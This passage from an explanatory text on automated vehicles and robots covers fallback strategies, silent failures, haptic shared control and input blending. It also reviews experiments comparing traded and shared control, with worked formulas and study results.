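In April 2026, SAE International objected that the draft rules would not require anyone to report a vehicle that had stopped in an unsafe place (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The draft also did not define "unsafe place". These omissions matter because Regulation 157 allows a car to stop in its own lane. Above 60 km/h, the regulation allows only systems that can change lanes during the fallback, but the car may not find room to do so in dense traffic.

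A car in a live motorway lane can stop at once or carry on to a refuge. Carrying on is safer if

danger per minute of driving × minutes to the refuge < danger per minute of standing × minutes until help arrives

assuming that the refuge itself is safe. If help takes 20 minutes and the refuge is 2 minutes away, the car should carry on unless each minute of driving is more than ten times as dangerous as a minute of standing in the lane. With one side sensor broken, it probably should. With no view ahead, it should stop. Gentler braking can also help. From 130 km/h, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² stops in about 160 metres, but at 1 m/s² it travels 650 metres and might reach a hard shoulder on the way.

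An aeroplane cannot stop in the air. It can hold its height and circle, but a person or the machine has to land it before the fuel runs out. If the machine cannot land and the only pilot is asleep, circling only postpones the crash. Releasing the pilot from duty would be acceptable only if the machine could land by itself or somebody else could reliably take over in time.

**A drone with a lost link.** Here the request itself cannot reach the operator, however alert they are, so the loss of the link has to trigger the fallback. The drone can hover in case the link returns, for at most

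battery time left − flight time to a landing place − reserve

A drone with 15 minutes of battery, an 8-minute flight to its landing place and a 2-minute reserve can hover for 5 minutes. If a headwind lengthens the flight to 11 minutes, it can hover for only 2. The drone therefore has to keep recalculating how long it can hover. It also needs a way to detect people standing at the landing place.

If a surgical robot is holding tissue when nobody takes over, freezing could tear the tissue, because the patient's breathing keeps moving it against the rigid arm. Letting go could start a bleed. The arm might instead keep a light grip and yield as the tissue moves, for as long as the tissue can tolerate it. The safest option depends on the tissue and the stage of the operation, so the designer has to choose a fallback for each stage. Where none is good enough, the robot should get the surgeon's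 attention before it closes its grip. The strong route planner follows the same rule when it arranges the handover at the lay-by, before the road that the car cannot drive.

### What no fallback catches

A fallback starts only when the machine has detected a problem. Regulation 157 requires the car to recognise every situation in which the driver must take over, and to check itself continuously for faults. But in a silent failure the car doesn't detect the problem, so it doesn't ask the driver to take over or start a fallback.

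Silent failures, the problems a car doesn't detect, can easily cause more crashes than all the problems the protocol handles. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 dangerous problems and detects 990 of them. If 1% of the takeover requests go unanswered, about 10 cars use their fallback. If one fallback in 100 ends in a crash, the expected number of crashes is 0.1. If half of the 10 undetected problems end in a crash, there are 5 more. Halving the number of unanswered requests would prevent 0.05 crashes, while detecting one more problem would prevent 0.5. A manufacturer in this position should improve detection before it works on louder alarms.

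A second sensor of a different kind can reveal some failures that would otherwise be silent, because the car can call the driver or slow down when the two sensors disagree. If each sensor misses 1% of obstacles independently, both miss only one in 10,000. But if a tenth of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects both, such as thick fog, both miss about one in 1,000. Responding to disagreements also causes more false alarms.

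Some faults disable the fallback as well. The United Nations regulation lists loss of power, brake failure and a sudden loss of tyre pressure as examples of severe vehicle failures. Under the regulation, a car with a severe failure may no longer meet the requirements and must only aim to return control safely to the driver, so in the worst case safety depends again on a person who may be reading.

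Engineers can make this rarer by giving the fallback its own power supply, computer and brake circuit. The car can also keep an up-to-date stopping path in memory to follow if its sensors fail. But separate hardware does not help if both computers run the same faulty software.

### Whether a robot with a good fallback needs an operator

If a machine can always reach safety unaided, it is hard to see why it should call anyone. To test this objection, let f be the expected harm from a fallback, t the expected harm when an operator takes over in time, and q the share of requests that go unanswered. A machine that goes straight to its fallback causes an expected harm of f. One that asks first causes

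(1 − q) · t + q · f

which is less than f only if t is less than f. The share of unanswered requests affects how much harm asking prevents, but not whether it prevents any.

The objection is right about immediate safety when the fallback is perfect, because f is then zero and asking the driver to take over cannot make the robot safer. Asking may even make things worse, since hurried drivers sometimes take over badly. But few fallbacks are perfect. A car that stops on a motorway puts its occupants and the traffic behind at some risk, and a driver who takes over calmly, well before an exit, probably creates less risk. If drivers answer 99% of 1,000 such requests, 10 cars have to stop instead of 1,000.

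A robot that is safe may still be stuck. A robot vacuum cleaner that has finished one floor can wait harmlessly at the foot of the stairs, but somebody has to carry it up. Zilberstein suggests that it could text its owner and wait. The owner has no deadline, so it doesn't matter how long they take to respond or what they were doing before.

Where standing still is safe, designers can avoid urgent handovers by having the robot stop before it calls for help. A delivery robot that meets roadworks can pull to the side of the pavement and then call its operator. The operator can finish with another robot and study the camera images before taking control, and a slow response only makes the delivery late.

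## How continuous shared control works and where it fails

Where stopping to call for help is dangerous, designers can use shared control, which avoids the handover by keeping the operator in control the whole time. The drawback is that the operator has to keep steering.

### Two forces on one steering wheel

Haptic shared control of a car runs as a loop that repeats many times a second:

1. The machine computes a path, such as the centre of the lane.
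2. It predicts how far the car will stray from that path.
3. It converts the error into a torque (a turning force), which a motor applies to the steering wheel.
4. The driver feels the torque, and either relaxes and lets the wheel turn or pushes back.
5. The sum of the torques turns the wheel, and the car responds.

Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017), in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, used a simple rule for the third step:

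torque = (0.08 · position error + 0.9 · heading error) · 2

Both errors are predictions for 0.7 seconds ahead. If the car is predicted to be 0.2 metres off centre but pointing the right way, the machine applies a very light torque of 0.032 newton-metres. Over a whole drive, the machine's torque averaged 0.21 newton-metres and the driver's 0.76, so the driver could easily override it.

To describe what happens when the two disagree, Izadi and Ghasemi (2020), in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, model the driver's arms and the machine's motor as springs. Each spring pulls the wheel towards a different target angle. If the wheel is at rest and the road exerts no torque on it, the two pulls balance at

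wheel angle = (k_human · θ_human + k_machine · θ_machine) / (k_human + k_machine)

where each k is a stiffness and each θ a target angle. Suppose that the driver steers for 10 degrees left and the machine for 10 degrees right, each with a stiffness of 0.1 newton-metres per degree. The wheel stays straight, and both push with 1 newton-metre. If the driver's arms become three times as stiff, the wheel moves to 5 degrees left, and the driver has to push with 1.5 newton-metres to hold it there. Drivers change their stiffness by gripping harder, using both hands or tensing opposing muscles.

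### The four settings of the Delft controller

A single torque rule mixes up several design decisions. Van Paassen, Boink and colleagues (2017), in *Four design choices for haptic shared control*, separated them in a controller developed at Delft University of Technology. Vreugdenhil, Barendswaard and colleagues (2019), in *Complementing Haptic Shared Control with visual feedback for obstacle avoidance*, used it with these settings:

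- The *reference path* is the course that the machine steers towards. Vreugdenhil and colleagues recorded several manual drives and averaged them, so that the car would pass obstacles roughly as a person would.
- The *level of haptic support* sets how much torque the machine supplies in advance to follow that path, for instance on the way into a bend.
- The *strength of haptic feedback* sets how hard the machine pushes when the car has strayed from the path.
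- The *level of haptic authority* sets how stiff the wheel is, and so how hard a driver has to push to steer somewhere else.

With high support and low authority, the steering wheel turns into a bend almost by itself, but the driver can easily overrule it. With low support and high authority, the machine gives little help with the turn but strongly resists the driver's attempts to overrule it.

Engineers have often tuned such controllers by feel. In *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering*, Huijsing, Pool and colleagues (2026) first analysed the settings with a computer model of a driver. This analysis indicated that the level of support was a main contributor to how well driver and machine steered together. They then varied the level of support in a driving simulator. Drivers liked the system better as support rose to a value of 1, while the conflict between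 the two torques fell by 70% and steering effort by 81%. These reductions are good for comfort, but a driver who barely has to steer may have less reason to stay involved.

### Blending commands in software

Many robots have no physical link between the operator's joystick and the wheels or joints. Their software can instead blend the two commands. With a as the human's weight instead of the robot's, the blending formula given earlier becomes

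u = a · u_human + (1 − a) · u_machine

If the operator commands 0.8 metres per second, the machine's command is 0.2 because a wall is close, and the weight a is 0.5, the robot moves at 0.5 metres per second. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) describes a robot with a fixed weight of 0.5, which its designers chose by rule of thumb. The operator can switch the blending on with a button when it would help.

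The spring formula is also a weighted average, with a = k_human / (k_human + k_machine). In haptic shared control, though, the driver can change the weight by tensing their arms, and can feel the disagreement. In input blending, the software sets the weight, and the operator may notice only that the robot is not going where they pointed it.

*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) lists some factors designers use to set the weight, including the machine's confidence in its path, the operator's reliability and the need to prevent unsafe motion. A risk-based rule might lower *a* as an obstacle gets nearer, while an intent-based rule lowers it as the machine becomes surer of what the operator is trying to do.

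Suppose a robot arm's software starts by assigning equal probability to the user wanting a cup or a bottle. The user moves the joystick in a way that is four times as likely for someone reaching for the cup as for someone reaching for the bottle, which raises the estimated probability of the cup to 80%. A second such movement raises it to 94%, and the software takes most of the control to help the user reach the cup. If the user was only going round the cup to reach the bottle, they have lost most of their influence just when they need to correct the robot.

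Trautman also derives a weight from probability theory:

a = s / (s + g)

where s is the machine's uncertainty about its own plan, measured as a variance, and g is how far the machine may depart from the operator's command. With g = 1, the human's weight is 0.75 when s is 3 and falls to 0.5 when s is 1. This gives the operator more say when the machine is less sure, but it does nothing about a machine that is sure and wrong.

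### Two safe commands, one collision

Averaging two safe commands can produce a dangerous one. Suppose a post stands straight ahead of a powered wheelchair. The user steers 20 degrees left and the machine steers 20 degrees right, and either command would clear the post. If the two are weighted equally (a = 0.5), they cancel out and the wheelchair drives straight into the post.

*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) reports such collisions from a search for situations where blending fails. The search varied the positions of a goal and of an obstacle that stood between the goal and a robot arm. The arm sometimes hit the obstacle even when the human's input was nearly optimal, because the human's and the robot's inputs pointed to opposite sides of it.

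One common safeguard ignores the operator's command if it would cause a collision. In *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016), this protects a distracted operator who drives towards an obstacle that only the robot has detected. It would not protect the wheelchair, because neither command was unsafe on its own. The software also has to check the blended command and, if that would cause a collision, find a better response than stopping in front of the post.

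Trautman traces the problem to the order of the calculation. The machine picks its single best plan without considering the operator, and only then averages it with the operator's command. He proposes keeping all the machine's plans and choosing the one that does best on safety, efficiency and agreement with the operator together. He measures agreement as

exp(−d² / 2g)

where d is the difference between the plan and what the operator is trying to do. In the wheelchair example, suppose that passing on the right is 1.5 times as good by the machine's own measure, and that g is 400. The left-hand plan matches the user's command, so it scores 1. The right-hand plan is 40 degrees away and scores 1.5 × 0.14, or about 0.2. The wheelchair therefore goes left, as the user intended. Trautman's case for this method is mathematical, and it leaves open whether people find such a wheelchair easier to steer.

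Some commands can't be averaged. A robot that can only move along grid lines has no move between "up" and "right". *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) solves this by blending the probabilities of each command. With a = 0.7, a robot whose operator chooses "up" while the machine chooses "right" would go up 70% of the time. This keeps the blend well defined, but an operator might find it odd that the same command has different effects.

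### What sharing is meant to secure

Supporters of shared control accept these complications because they want the operator already involved in control when the machine reaches its limits. Their case does not depend on accuracy, which may improve only slightly. In Melman and colleagues' simulator, continuous guidance reduced the average distance from the lane centre from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres.

*Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) starts from design guidelines that call for continuous communication between human and machine, with the human keeping final authority. Abbink expands on this in the debate that de Winter and colleagues published, arguing that a driver who holds the wheel can feel when the machine steers badly and respond with the same fast reflexes people use in walking or cycling. The driver can also correct the car without switching the system off, whereas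 many lane-centring systems disengage as soon as the driver steers. Because the driver never stops steering, their skill should also fade less.

The software can also use the driver's corrections to adjust the reference path. If a driver always gives parked cars more room than the path allows, the software can shift the path farther from them. Abbink compares the result to riding a horse, where rider and horse learn each other's habits through the reins. De Winter replies that riding takes considerable skill and injures many people.

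De Winter and colleagues consider it plausible that physical involvement keeps drivers engaged, but say there is little evidence for it so far.

### When driver and machine pull in different directions

If a driver decides to stay behind a lorry while the car's software begins to overtake it, the two work against each other at the steering wheel for some seconds. De Winter points out that some of these *torque conflicts* are inevitable, because software that infers the driver's intentions will sometimes be wrong. The conflicts are tiring and annoying, and a driver who switches the system off because of them gets no help at all. In a survey, drivers of commercially available cars gave lane-keeping assistance lower trust ratings than adaptive cruise control, and discomfort was one of the explanations.

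One problem is that a torque conveys only what the machine is doing at that moment. A push to the left could be the start of a lane change or a small correction. Vreugdenhil and colleagues tried to solve this with a display over the road scene. It showed the car's predicted path and the sharpest turns the car could make at its current speed, and an arc changed from grey to red if it would soon take the car off the road.

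Twenty-six people drove at about 85 km/h with the display alone, with haptic guidance alone, with both, and with neither. Obstacles appeared either 1.85 or 4.7 seconds ahead. Adding the display to the guidance reduced steering activity on straight roads and made the system more acceptable to drivers, but they also passed the obstacles with slightly less room. Perhaps they needed less room because they could judge the gap better, though the smaller gap might matter on a real road.

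Another option is to let the machine give way. Izadi and Ghasemi propose a controller that keeps adjusting its own stiffness to minimise the sum of penalties for departing from the driver's target angle, departing from the machine's target angle, and the torque between driver and machine. In the earlier spring example, the driver had to apply 1.5 newton-metres to hold the wheel at 5 degrees left. If the machine cuts its stiffness to a third, the driver needs only 0.5 newton-metres to hold the same angle.

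The same controller can also stiffen. In the simulations, it yielded when the aim was to return control to the driver, and took more authority when the driver was not steering enough to avoid an obstacle. No people took part, so the results depend on the spring model of the driver. If the machine mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, this design may make it hardest to overrule just when the driver should do so.

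### Robot arms that give way

Jadav, Heidersberger and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy via Variable Impedance Control and Virtual Potential Fields*, built adaptive authority into a real robot arm for jobs such as assembling furniture with a person. The arm learns a movement from a single demonstration, including how hard to press. While it works, it compares the forces on it with those it expects. The difference sets a number h, from 0 when the robot leads to 1 when the human does, and then

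stiffness = (1 − h) · maximum stiffness

speed along the learned path = (1 − h)² · normal speed

The arm barely responds to a light touch. A push that raises h to 0.5 halves the arm's stiffness and cuts its speed to a quarter of normal. At 0.9, the arm has a tenth of its normal stiffness and hardly moves by itself, so the person can guide it by hand. Engineers can make h rise faster than it falls, so the arm yields quickly and resumes gradually.

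The person can easily take over by pushing anywhere on the arm, but the arm cannot distinguish a deliberate push from an accidental one. If someone bumps into it, yielding is right for that person's safety, but it also interrupts the task. An arm pressing two glued boards together, for example, would stop pressing. Jadav and colleagues tuned the sensitivity by hand, and a setting that suits polishing may not suit drilling.

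When h reaches 1, only the human is moving the arm, so shared control has become traded control. This handover is much easier than the one facing a driver who was reading, because the person is already touching the robot and has chosen when to take over.

For a remote arm, the guiding force can act on the operator's hand controller. *A Task-Specific Analysis of the Benefit of Haptic Shared Control During Telemanipulation* (Boessenkool, Abbink and colleagues) suggests this as another way to help operators, because engineers still cannot perfectly reproduce the forces that a distant arm encounters.

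### When the driver can't feel whether it is on

Guidance torque is small when the car is close to the reference path, so a driver who steers well may feel nothing. Drivers may also miss the guidance when they grip the wheel lightly or take their foot off a haptic gas pedal to coast towards a traffic light. They then can't tell by feel whether the system is working or has switched off.

Volvo's Pilot Assist, which de Winter classes as haptic shared control, addresses this with status lights and warnings to keep hands on the wheel. He takes this as a sign that shared control needs some of the same displays as traded control, and cites a study in which such displays contributed to a higher workload than in manual driving. Engineers could make the forces stronger, but every conflict would then take more physical effort from the driver.

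### Faster driving

Drivers may use haptic steering assistance to go faster instead of driving more safely. Many earlier experiments used a fixed speed, so this effect could not appear. Melman and colleagues let 24 people choose their own speed in a simulator. They drove a 1.8-metre-wide car along a single 2.2-metre-wide lane with cones on both edges, and had to hit as few cones as possible.

Participants drove with no guidance, with continuous guidance, and with two versions of guidance meant to prevent speeding. One version faded out as the car's speed rose from 125 to 130 km/h. The other, called bandwidth guidance, acted only when the car was about to be more than 0.2 metres off centre.

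| Guidance | Average speed | Time outside the lane | Workload rating (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105.7 km/h | 7.2% | 48 |
| Continuous | 113.3 km/h | 3.4% | 33 |
| Fades out above 125 km/h | 106.4 km/h | 3.3% | 33 |
| Bandwidth | 108.3 km/h | 3.9% | 42 |

With continuous guidance, drivers went 7.6 km/h faster than without it, yet on this road they spent less time outside the lane and so hit fewer cones. The higher speed gives a car about 15% more kinetic energy, which would have been a disadvantage if a pedestrian had been in the way. An earlier experiment found no difference in speed, but it compared separate groups of people, which makes a small effect harder to detect.

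The fading version almost eliminated the increase and kept the improvement in lane-keeping. With it, 14 of the 24 drivers never went above 125 km/h, so they never lost any guidance during the test. They had felt it fade in a practice drive, and knowing that they would lose it was apparently enough to keep their speed down. De Winter suggests the simpler remedy of limiting the car's speed directly. The fading version leaves a driver who speeds anyway without help when the car is hardest to control, and a limiter would avoid that drawback.

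### Depending on the guidance

People who practise a movement while a machine guides their hand often learn it no better than people who practise without guidance, and sometimes worse. De Winter uses this finding to question whether shared control preserves skill. A driver may be learning to steer a car that helps, which is a different task from steering unaided. It is unknown whether years of guided driving erode skill more or less than years of traded control.

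The short-term effect is easier to show. Melman and colleagues cite a simulator study in which the guidance failed just before a bend and drivers swung dangerously from side to side, presumably because their arms had adapted to the assistance. Bandwidth guidance reduced this problem in the same study. Melman's version applied no torque 84% of the time, so drivers mostly steered for themselves. But it relieved them of less work, and on average they stayed no closer to the lane centre than in manual driving.

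De Winter and colleagues also suggest that after long use a driver may become "physically engaged (hands-on) but mentally distracted (mind-off)". Following a gentle push round a familiar bend takes little thought. Holding the wheel did not make the Volvo test-track drivers described earlier respond any better to the obstacle, although they were supervising an automated car rather than sharing control of it. Designers have no complete solution. A sensor can detect hands on the wheel and a camera can detect eyes on the road, but neither can detect whether the driver is thinking about the traffic.

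### What sharing costs in attention

Shared control takes up the operator's time even when it works as intended. The drivers with continuous guidance rated their workload about a third lower than in manual driving, but they could not turn away from driving to read an email. Abbink accepts this, but replies that drivers who remain responsible for the car should not be reading in traded control either.

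The drawback is greater for someone in charge of several robots, because a robot that needs continuous input limits its operator to one robot, just as constant monitoring does. De Winter and colleagues note that researchers have devised ways to share control of several robots together. An operator might steer a whole formation with one joystick, for example, but could not steer five delivery robots on five different streets. The operator would have to stop steering four of them, and control of those four would then be traded.

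## Experiments that compare traded and shared control

Shared control demands attention, so a designer needs to know how much safer it makes the same machine. Few experiments measure this directly. De Winter and colleagues point to 189 studies of take-over warnings alone, but they found only a few articles that compared traded and shared control. The two they cite are Metcalfe and colleagues (2010) and van Dintel's experiment on drivers who had to break off a game to take the wheel.

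### What a fair comparison needs

Experiments that compare traded and shared control have to use the same automation for both. Otherwise, differences in the software may explain the result. De Winter and colleagues call identical algorithms a key part of honest evaluation, but using the same algorithm may not be enough. They describe a 2012 experiment by Mulder and colleagues in which drivers with haptic guidance kept to their lane better than the guidance did alone, with the driver's hands off the wheel. The guidance forces were fairly small, and a controller tuned to steer alone would have applied more force, so the hands-off result is a poor measure of traded control.

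Experiments also have to test both forms of control with the same failures, occurring at realistic rates. Letting the machine work alone will look best if it never fails in the test, and keeping the operator involved will look best if it fails every few minutes.

Operators also need to know their role, because what they expect of the machine affects how closely they watch it. In many of the comparisons, drivers under traded control still had to monitor the machine while it drove, so the results are weaker evidence about traded control that frees drivers from monitoring.

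### When the machine fails silently

De Winter and colleagues describe one of the strongest results in favor of shared control, from an experiment by Flemisch and colleagues (2008). The automation failed without warning just before a bend, leaving the driver in manual control. Drivers who had been sharing the steering stayed in their lane, while all those who had left it to the automation drove off the road.

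Some geometry shows why the bend matters. A car that carries straight on into a bend of radius R drifts sideways by about

d² / 2R

after d metres. With a radius of 500 metres and 0.85 metres to spare on each side, it leaves its lane after 29 metres, which takes about 1 second at 100 km/h. By the earlier estimate, an average supervising driver needs 1.6 seconds to act even with a signal. A driver who shares control is already turning the wheel and only has to turn it a little further.

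The result could be different on a straight road, where a car pointing half a degree off course would take 3.5 seconds to leave its lane. That gives a watchful supervisor a fair chance to correct it. De Winter objects that such an experiment combines poorly informed drivers with a complete sensor failure at the worst possible moment. But the timing hardly matters for a released driver, because someone who is reading may not notice a silent failure on either road.

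Petermeijer and colleagues (2022) tested a milder fault on a test track, using the same control algorithm for traded and shared control. The car followed a path close to a parked car. Drivers in traded control took over, which switched the automation off. Drivers in shared control could correct the path with the automation still on, but felt the wheel push back. Drivers preferred shared control, according to de Winter and colleagues, although both versions could become annoying.

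Shared control suits this kind of fault because a small error needs only a small correction, but the driver has to be watching the parked car. Under traded control, a driver who has handed over authority would not be watching it, so the designer would have to make the path acceptable without any correction.

### Obstacles that only one partner can detect

Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, tested human and machine failures together. In a simulator at the University of Michigan, 11 people steered a vehicle that travelled at a constant 10 metres per second. They met ten obstacles on each run, and could see each one about 4 seconds ahead. The experimenters hid two of the ten from the driver and another two from the automation, and told the drivers so in advance. They compared three schemes:

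- **Autopilot** was monitored traded control. The machine steered until the driver pressed a button on the wheel.
- **Haptic shared control** let the driver and the machine push on the wheel throughout.
- **Active safety** left the steering to the driver until the machine expected a collision. The machine then took over with a stronger torque, while the driver's hands stayed on the wheel.

Autopilot and haptic shared control used identical controller settings, which makes the comparison between them unusually fair.

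| Scheme | Hits when both could detect the obstacle | Hits when only the machine could | Hits when only the driver could | All obstacles hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haptic shared control | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 | 1.8% |
| Autopilot | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 3.0% |
| Active safety | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 6.7% |

A driver or machine working alone hit the 20% of obstacles it could not detect, so all three schemes helped a great deal. Haptic shared control had the fewest hits, but only four fewer than Autopilot out of 330 obstacles. The choice of scheme had no statistically significant effect on the number of hits.

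The only clear difference was that active safety did badly when only the machine could detect the obstacle. Drivers saw no reason for the wheel's sudden turn, and some probably resisted it. De Winter and colleagues quote a remark from the same experiment that participants were often unwilling to let go of the wheel.

Combining driver and machine also created a few new errors. Together they hit 9 of 594 obstacles that both could detect, though neither hit any such obstacle alone.

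When the machine missed an obstacle, the vehicle began to swerve slightly earlier with haptic sharing than under Autopilot, on average 9.7 metres before the obstacle rather than 8.3. At this speed the difference is only 0.14 seconds. However, these drivers knew that the machine would miss two obstacles on every 90-second run, so they had good reason to watch it. After an hour without a fault, a driver using Autopilot might start to swerve much later.

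### Emergency steering and the break-even point

A second Michigan study, *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (2020), gives less support to shared control. Forty-eight people drove in a simulator whose automation could steer for them in an emergency. One of the three schemes disconnected the steering wheel, giving the machine full control. In the other two, both the driver and the machine could affect the steering, and the machine resisted the driver strongly in one and weakly in the other. Strong resistance led to fewer collisions when the machine steered correctly, but more when it was at fault.

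The correct manoeuvre always avoided a pedestrian. In one kind of fault, the machine steered into oncoming traffic. De Winter used the results to estimate what would happen in 1,000 emergencies if the machine steered correctly in 99% of them and into traffic in 1%:

| Who controls the steering | Expected collisions |
|---|---|
| Machine alone (traded control) | 10 |
| Shared, with strong guidance | 55 |
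| Shared, with weak guidance | 228 |

The machine alone collides in the ten manoeuvres it gets wrong and succeeds in the rest. With strong guidance, at least 45 of the 55 collisions must happen while the machine is steering correctly, because it is wrong only ten times. Drivers therefore turn about one in 20 correct manoeuvres into collisions with strong guidance, and more than one in five with weak guidance.

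This estimate depends on how reliable the machine is. Let r be the share of emergencies in which it steers correctly. Let f be the collision rate when it is wrong and s the rate when it is right, with T for traded and S for shared control. The overall collision rates are then

traded: (1 − r) · f_T + r · s_T

shared: (1 − r) · f_S + r · s_S

Setting the two equal and collecting the terms in r gives the break-even reliability:

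r = (f_T − f_S) / [(f_T − f_S) + (s_S − s_T)]

The first difference is the share of collisions that sharing control prevents when the machine is wrong, and the second is the share it adds when the machine is right. If both are positive, traded control is safer above the break-even point and shared control is safer below it.

In De Winter's estimate, f_T is 1 and s_T is 0. Strong guidance has an s_S of about 0.05, so the break-even point depends on how many wrong manoeuvres the driver manages to correct:

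| Wrong manoeuvres that the driver corrects | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|
| One in ten | 67% |
| Half | 91% |
| All | 95% |

At 99% reliability, traded control therefore has fewer collisions even if a driver sharing control corrects every wrong manoeuvre. De Winter also claims that traded control would have fewer collisions at 75% reliability. With strong guidance, that can be true only if drivers corrected fewer than about one in seven wrong manoeuvres.

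If a better shared controller let drivers correct half of the wrong manoeuvres and spoil only 0.5% of the correct ones, the break-even point would rise to 99%. To make sharing competitive with a very reliable machine, a designer should therefore concentrate on keeping drivers from spoiling correct manoeuvres.

The obstacle experiment doesn't give a useful break-even point. There were fewer hits with haptic sharing than with Autopilot when the machine could detect the obstacle (4 against 9 of 264), and one more when it could not. Both differences are in the opposite direction from those in the emergency estimate, and they are too small to support a calculation.

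The two Michigan studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Both are consistent with the idea that sharing control causes trouble when the machine makes a sudden manoeuvre that a driver with hands on the wheel does not expect. In the emergency study, the machine intervened suddenly while the driver was steering. The closest match in the obstacle experiment is active safety, which also had the most collisions. In that experiment, an Autopilot driver had already given up the steering before the obstacle appeared, and a driver in haptic shared control was already used to the machine's push.

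### Why calling back a released operator is different

Emergency steering passes control from the driver to the machine, while a take-over request passes it from the machine to the driver. In the emergency study, the driver was already steering when the machine intervened, and could often do best by not interfering. A driver who receives a take-over request starts out of the loop and has to act.

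The collision rates also mean different things. In emergency steering, s_T is zero because a correct machine completes the manoeuvre by itself. But after a correct take-over request, the driver still has to deal with the problem, and some drivers will respond late or badly.

To use the break-even formula for released control, r has to be the share of problems that the machine detects and announces in time. Suppose that silent failures cause harm 90% of the time with a released operator and 30% of the time with one who shares control. Announced problems cause harm 0.1% of the time with the released operator, because the machine has a good fallback, and 1% of the time under sharing. The break-even point is then

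0.6 / (0.6 + 0.009) = 98.5%

A machine that announces 99% of its problems would be safer with a released operator, while one that announces 98% would be safer with shared control. If the fallback were worse and announced problems caused harm 0.5% of the time, the break-even point would rise to 99.2%, and shared control would be safer for both machines. These numbers are invented, and none of the driving experiments measured all four rates for a released operator.

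In the emergency study, disconnecting the wheel did not significantly change the time needed to hand control back to the driver. But these drivers had been driving moments earlier, so the result may not hold for someone who has been reading for half an hour.

### Handing control back gradually

A machine can also let the operator do something else for most of a journey and share control only during the handover. This might help drivers through the unsteady steering that often follows an abrupt take-over.

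Van Dintel tested this in a moving-base simulator with 30 drivers. The car drove itself at 100 km/h while they played Angry Birds on a screen beside them. It prompted them to take over when a stationary car was blocking the lane 5 or 7 seconds ahead. Each driver took over 20 times. In half of the take-overs, the driver got full control of the steering at once. In the other half, the car stopped controlling speed but kept guiding the steering through a 4-second lane change. The experiment therefore tested released control, with the same steering controller and obstacles in both conditions.

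In *Transitioning back from sae-l3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control*, Van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues (2020) report that drivers first reacted after about 2 seconds with the shorter time budget and 2.6 seconds with the longer one. The type of handover made no significant overall difference to reaction time, which is unsurprising because the two methods differed only after the driver had acted. With guidance, drivers steered clear of the obstacle's path sooner, swerved less sharply and turned the wheel more slowly.

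Each driver's path also varied less with guidance. Van Dintel measured this variation around the driver's own average path, so the result shows more consistent steering. Some of the consistency may have come from the machine, which nudged drivers towards the same standard lane change every time. The result doesn't show that drivers would have steered better after the guidance ended.

However, drivers with the guidance left less room as they passed the obstacle. A driver who reacted 2 seconds into a 5-second time budget had 3 seconds left, but the guided lane change took 4. The guidance was therefore still holding the car back from the next lane when the car drew level with the obstacle. Drivers and machine also pushed against each other more when the budget was short, which left drivers little time to correct for it. Van Dintel recommends adapting the guided path to the situation, which in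 this example would mean aiming to finish the lane change within 3 seconds.

Drivers collided with the obstacle four times after an abrupt handover and once after a gradual one. This difference could be due to chance, because if both methods were equally safe, five collisions would split at least this unevenly about three times in eight. Researchers would need roughly 1,300 take-overs with each method to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference of this size, and van Dintel had 300. A timing error also gave drivers 5 seconds instead of 7 in 45 of the abrupt handovers, so abrupt handovers were more likely to go wrong.

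The other safety measures exclude these five failures. Van Dintel replaced each collision with the average of that driver's other results, so the figures for clearance and swerving cover only drivers who responded in time. Gradual handover may help those drivers, but it could not help a driver who never responded, because the guidance began only when the driver acted.

In *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues tested blending the driver's pedal and steering inputs with automated ones during the handover. Thirty-two people in a simulator followed another car along a misty city road. When the automation handed over control, the driver received either full control or half of it, with the other half coming from software that copied a recorded drive by an experienced driver. The car in front braked as hard as it could, either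 at the moment of the takeover request or 1 second later.

With blending, drivers kept a larger minimum *time to collision*, which is how long the cars would take to hit each other if neither changed speed. In the more urgent case, this minimum rose by more than 0.2 seconds for 26 of the 32 drivers, stayed about the same for five and fell for one. Several drivers still crashed with blending in that case. Drivers also tended to brake later with blending, perhaps because they expected the machine to help.

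A fixed half share could cause problems if the software does not brake. If a driver at 50 km/h brakes at 8 m/s² and the software does nothing, the car slows at only 4 m/s², and its stopping distance doubles from 12 to 24 metres. Zhou and colleagues instead link poor results to mental overload, but the group that did worse had only one driver. The researchers also asked the drivers to monitor the road, so the experiment does not show how blending would work for someone who had stopped watching.

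Lv, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface*, tested a gradual handover in a real car with 26 people at 10 metres per second. The steering wheel guided drivers firmly at first, then gave only slight corrections once they were steering well. Drivers' steering first settled 4.4 seconds after the request to take over. In the comparison condition, where the machine's torque faded at a fixed rate, this took about 8 seconds.

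The experiment compared two gradual ways of sharing the handover and did not test an abrupt switch or emergencies. Lv and colleagues do cite an earlier experiment in which shared handovers had advantages over shutting off the automation immediately. The steering may have settled sooner partly because the automation was still steadying the wheel, and drivers might steer less smoothly once that help ends.

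**What a gradual handover costs in time.** The machine has to keep working while it shares control, so the operator's first action and the period of sharing both have to fit into the time budget:

take-over time + duration of sharing ≤ time budget

The earlier estimate from take-over experiments is that one driver in 20 needs more than 5.3 seconds to act, and one in 100 needs more than 7.4 seconds. If control is then shared for 4 seconds, a driver who takes 5.3 seconds to act gets full control after 9.3 seconds, just within a 10-second budget. A driver who takes 7.4 seconds would still be sharing control when the machine reached its limit.

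Some machines can keep helping beyond that point, because a limit rarely affects every function at once. Van Dintel's car could still follow a lane after it had requested help with the obstacle. But if a car requests help because its cameras have failed, it may no longer be able to locate the lane, and its guidance could push the driver off the road. Such a car should hand over the steering completely or start its fallback.

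### Mobile robots and robot arms

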